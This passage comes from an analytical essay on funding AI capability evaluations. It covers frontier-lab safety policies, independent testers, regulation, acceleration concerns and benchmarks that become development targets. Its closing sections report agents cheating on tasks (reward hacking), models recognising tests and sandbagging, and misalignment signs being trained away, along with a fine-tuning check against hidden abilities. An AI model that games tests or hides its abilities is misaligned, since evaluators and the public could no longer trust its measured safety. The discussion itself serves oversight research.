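The commitment to pause also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track. He did not think Anthropic had judged unreasonably, but he expected Risk Reports to be more honest if their conclusions did not trigger such severe consequences.

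Together with the events of May 2025, this suggests that the burden of the required protection matters as much as the quality of the test. Anthropic was willing to add filters and tighten security on uncertain evidence, but it would not commit to a pause on similar evidence. Better tests would narrow the grey zone, which was the aim of the 2025 evaluation call, but rules that demand more of a company would still need stronger evidence.

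Williams and Freund, of the AI governance institute GovAI, first reacted negatively to version 3 because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a report that admits a high risk while justifying a release would cause much less alarm than a pause, which would have been a credible warning. And they feared that other companies would weaken their policies without publishing similar reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they eventually decided it was better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

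Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that the old policy was unworkable but objected to the broken promise. He said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that the company had benefited from this impression. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression but did not think it had ever been a good idea for the company to bind itself this way. Either way, the episode damages the funder's theory, because a better test does little if the company can rewrite the rule before the test triggers it.

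### Outside testers

Companies have an incentive to play down the risks of their models, so Coefficient Giving did not want rules to depend on what they say about them. But outside testers often have too little time and access to test models thoroughly. *Evals projects I'd like to see* puts access and security ahead of every other area, and notes that AI companies can get significantly more out of their models than outsiders can.

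Anthropic has since tried a simpler solution than the cryptographic proofs and secure hardware suggested in the call. In October 2026 it started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

In November, METR published two assessments based on extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But even with this access, the evaluators could not be certain whether the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they already had.

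The companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows another limit. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The public now has an independent opinion on Anthropic's models but still cannot check most of the reasons for it.

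### What governments require

A forum user criticised *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, Open Philanthropy's announcement of its 2025 evaluation call, calling the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and arguing that tests such as Cybench could not inform any decision. The announcement's author replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not determine releases in the long term. The author defended the tests as useful but imperfect, and said they would need to be harder and more robust before people could rely on them.

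This reply is somewhat at odds with the announcement, whose main example was if-then commitments by companies. It is more consistent with Karnofsky's 2024 paper, in which he treated company policies as prototypes for regulation and suggested that governments might be able to write rules based on them in about two years.

By late 2026, laws relied on capability tests, but mostly indirectly. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the EU code has its own safety and security reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies use such frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable and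 to connect test results to decisions about development or release. To that extent, governments require companies to have rules but leave them much of the choice of thresholds and tests.

In Washington, President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for:

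- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended);
- an internal team to check those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- oversight by an independent committee of the board.

As Mascellino describes them, none of these provisions ties a specific capability to a specific protection. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation with only a vague reference to future laws.

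Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the speed of AI development, but he considered a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause was voluntary, as Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier.

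OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a new kind of if-then rule. Each company would set limits on its models' measured capabilities and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the effort on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not depend on the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it cannot replace a direct test of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

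## The objection that measuring capabilities would speed up AI or give false comfort

Anyone can use a good test of AI agents, including the companies that build them. A hard, realistic benchmark gives engineers a target and a quick way to check whether a change has helped. High scores can reveal a commercial use that investors had overlooked. Researchers also need a reasonably capable agent before they can measure what agents can do, so funding the measurement means funding some of the development too. For people who think society isn't ready for very powerful AI, all of this is a drawback because it leaves less time to prepare.

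Ajeya Cotra agreed with much of this. When she consulted others in the field in 2023, she told them she expected the work to shorten timelines to superhuman AI. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because the tests could convince people that timelines were short, if they were, and make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities.

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argues in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) that companies move on to new models before they have learned to get the most out of existing ones, leaving some abilities undiscovered. He says evaluators create unwarranted confidence if they miss those abilities, and improve AI in public if they find them and publish their methods.

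Open Philanthropy briefly addressed this objection at its 2023 webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. According to the slides, researchers could reduce the risk in some cases by keeping a benchmark private. The presenter personally thought that, for most benchmarks, the gains in consensus and governance outweighed the acceleration of AI. He referred the audience to a survey by Cotra for more discussion.

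### Cotra's survey

Cotra ran the survey because of the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates whether the action would do good, and the person with the most optimistic estimate tends to be the one who acts. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A funder can guard against this by asking other informed people and holding back if most of them object.

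Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects she hoped to fund. Thirty people replied. She published their overall views in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*:

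| Overall view of the call | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen were instinctively in favour and 11 felt torn, while the other three either disliked the idea or had no strong instinct. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views four or five out of five.

Most of the 47 people Cotra asked were in favour. Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, 25 would have been in favour and 18 against. She therefore had good reason to think that most of them did not want to stop her.

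It is harder to say how well the 47 represented informed opinion, because Cotra chose them herself. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and the main schools of thought, and she invited suggestions of people she had missed but received none. The 17 respondents who let her name them included Paul Christiano, who is her husband; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about Open Philanthropy's AI grants as an insider in *lukeprog's quick takes*. These people knew the subject well, but some had ties to the funder or to companies whose models the tests would measure. Consulting more people can correct one person's mistake much more easily than one the whole field shares.

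Cotra also told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, the good that the same money and time could do elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "Positive", but he put the chance that Cotra had something better to do at about 50%. The opportunity cost may have been substantial. In an outside tally of the funder's 2024 grants for technical AI safety, 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, though the tally covered only $28 million of the $46 million the funder later reported for that year.

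### Christiano's estimate

In July 2023, shortly before the survey, Christiano argued for sharing information about capabilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The evaluation team that later became METR had asked him to write it, but he spoke only for himself and did not consider the argument complete.

Christiano's argument about speed starts from what he calls an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, they were leaving many easy improvements for later. Making those improvements now speeds up progress today but leaves fewer easy gains for when investment grows. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later.

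He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. Safety researchers would then be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments would be more willing to act. Measured in present days, the calculation is:

net effect = (days recovered later × value of a later day) − 1

With Christiano's numbers this gives (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 0, so the speed-up does neither good nor harm. Both inputs are guesses, and modest changes to them reverse the answer:

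| Days recovered per day lost | Value of a later day | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 for the days recovered, and noted that the number could even be negative. He thought a later day would in many cases be worth much more than twice a present one. Some people believe that, instead of days being recovered, early progress builds momentum and makes later progress even faster, which would increase the losses.

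This calculation covers only the cost of acceleration. Christiano also saw a benefit, since he thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. For example, developers who underestimate their models are likely to spend too little on security, and governments react mainly to capabilities they know about. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times the costs. That leaves a wide margin for error, but if the benefits were a third as large as he thought and the costs twice as large, the ratio would fall to between 0.8 and 1.7, making the benefits and costs roughly equal.

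He thought the downsides were small because the people most eager to build powerful AI were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would add little, and because they understood their models better than outsiders did. He also doubted that useful ideas stay hidden for long. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering.

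Later evidence has weakened one part of the argument. Christiano considered agents an unusually safe kind of powerful AI because they work in steps that people can follow. He thought they might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that cheated on long tasks in runs that had appeared successful. The overhang calculation doesn't depend on agents being safe, but without that premise there is less reason to welcome faster progress on them.

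Christiano never proposed speeding up agents for the sake of safety, and said he would strongly discourage it. He also thought small groups should not act alone against the consensus on risk. He believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing this information. Cotra's survey soon provided some evidence for that, though he was one of the respondents.

### The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants

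Oliver Habryka answered the survey "Lean positive", but his view depended on what the money would buy. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that trained a leading model on many different games. He thought smaller runs to fine-tune existing models, costing less than about $1 million, would probably do more good than harm.

The first public dispute over particular grants came in July 2024, when a forum user, defun (2024), objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two recipients of the benchmark money were themselves developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton, whose stated goal was to build intelligent agents, received $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon, who received $547,452 for the benchmark of web-based office work, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source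 programming agent called OpenDevin.

Open Philanthropy had anticipated the problem. At the webinar, Max Nadeau said that researchers would often have to put some work into making an agent good enough to show what existing models could do, but he expected them to spend most of their effort on measurement. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund some agent building as a by-product, but not as the purpose of a grant.

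One commenter thought it could be right to fund the useful part of a researcher's work even if another part was harmful. The grant might subsidise the harmful part, but a funder can check a finished benchmark more easily than most research. The commenter also expected that without these benchmarks, developers would find other targets, but the public might have no equivalent source of information. The commenter was still mildly sceptical, because such projects often turn out to be underwhelming. Another reply mentioned a possible benefit in making AI safety attractive to academics. At about $1.5 million, the two grants would almost certainly be worth the money if they drew ten new people into the field, but probably not if they drew in one.

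Neubig's group produced what the call had asked for. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which credits an Open Philanthropy grant, simulates a small software company where an agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages its co-workers. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) notes that the agents ran on OpenHands. OpenHands was formerly called OpenDevin, so Neubig's academic and commercial work overlapped, but using existing software to measure models is also close to what Nadeau had described.

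Researchers at Princeton and Stanford thanked Open Philanthropy for funding *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a test of programming tasks that involve images, and *SWE-smith* (2025). *SWE-smith* is better evidence for the critics because it produces training data for programming agents. Neither paper's acknowledgements identify the grant. If the money came from the 2023 benchmark call, it supported a kind of work that the call had excluded.

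The effect on leading developers was probably small. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) lists a model trained on SWE-smith that scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The best open-source method before the paper's own had reached 62.4%. The paper also found that SWE-smith's data gave slightly worse results than a much smaller collection of tasks. Fine-tuning an existing open model of this size looks more like the work Habryka accepted than the frontier training he opposed.

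### Benchmarks as development targets

SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, is the clearest example of a benchmark becoming a target. John Yang and others created it at Princeton before Open Philanthropy issued its call, so it did not result from the grants. Few people paid attention to it at first. According to the podcast *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, it became the industry standard after Cognition launched Devin, a programming agent.

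OpenAI published a checked version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers competing for small leads on the test. By 2026, leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*.

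Developers clearly compete on public benchmarks, and they might have done the same with any successful test that Open Philanthropy funded. How much this competition sped up progress is far less certain. A commercial product made SWE-bench popular, and companies can write their own tests if they want something to work towards. OpenAI is now building private tests, which fits the commenter's argument that developers would find substitutes.

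TheAgentCompany has had a more modest influence on people who build agents. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) created an environment in which agents choose from a large set of tools. It based the environment on TheAgentCompany's simulated company, partly because that benchmark resembled real work more closely than others did. The realism that Open Philanthropy wanted for measuring agents is also useful for developing them.

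Replies to Alfour's post give another reason to think evaluators do little to speed up AI progress. METR had worked hard to improve agents' scores on its own tests, and by its own measurements it outperformed many commercial agent programs of the time. But OpenAI's additional training of its models produced much larger gains. This weakens the objection that evaluations speed up AI but strengthens the objection that they give false comfort, because developers may soon get far more out of a model than the evaluators who judged it safe.

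### False security

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about AI takeover, was one of the four who answered "No idea". He thought there was a good chance evaluations would miss the most important problems and give a false sense of security. He also thought even accurate tests might achieve little, because he saw no workable plan for responding to a dangerous result. He expected developers either to train away the warning signs and carry on, or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. Soares accepted that people probably needed to know what AI systems could do, but he wanted effort to go into different approaches to AI and into hard limits on capabilities, which evaluations might help enforce.

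Beth Barnes, the head of METR, described a similar danger in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She feared that a company would see signs of serious misalignment, wonder whether they were noise, and train the model to stop showing them. Afterwards the evidence would be too ambiguous to change anyone's plans. She also said that the people who designed the early evaluation rules had hoped to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and that the world was not doing what this would require.

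Soares's claim that there was no workable plan was too strong when applied to weapons advice from AI, since Anthropic added protections against it in 2025. The claim holds up better for the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause, and Karnofsky's "grey zone" largely describes companies that have worrying evidence but no agreed response.

False comfort is more likely when models can recognise tests, and developers have reported signs of this in recent models. During a test, such a model may behave better than usual or deliberately do badly (called sandbagging), so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. High scores can also mislead, because a model may have cheated or memorised the answers. The calls' emphasis on realism may help, since realistic tasks should be harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use, but it cannot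 guarantee that a model will show what it can do.

As a partial check for hidden knowledge, Barnes suggested fine-tuning a model on some questions about a subject and watching how quickly it improves. If it improves unusually fast, it had probably already learned much of the material. Barnes thought a model would have to be much more intelligent to deliberately underperform during simple fine-tuning of this kind than during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at a task.
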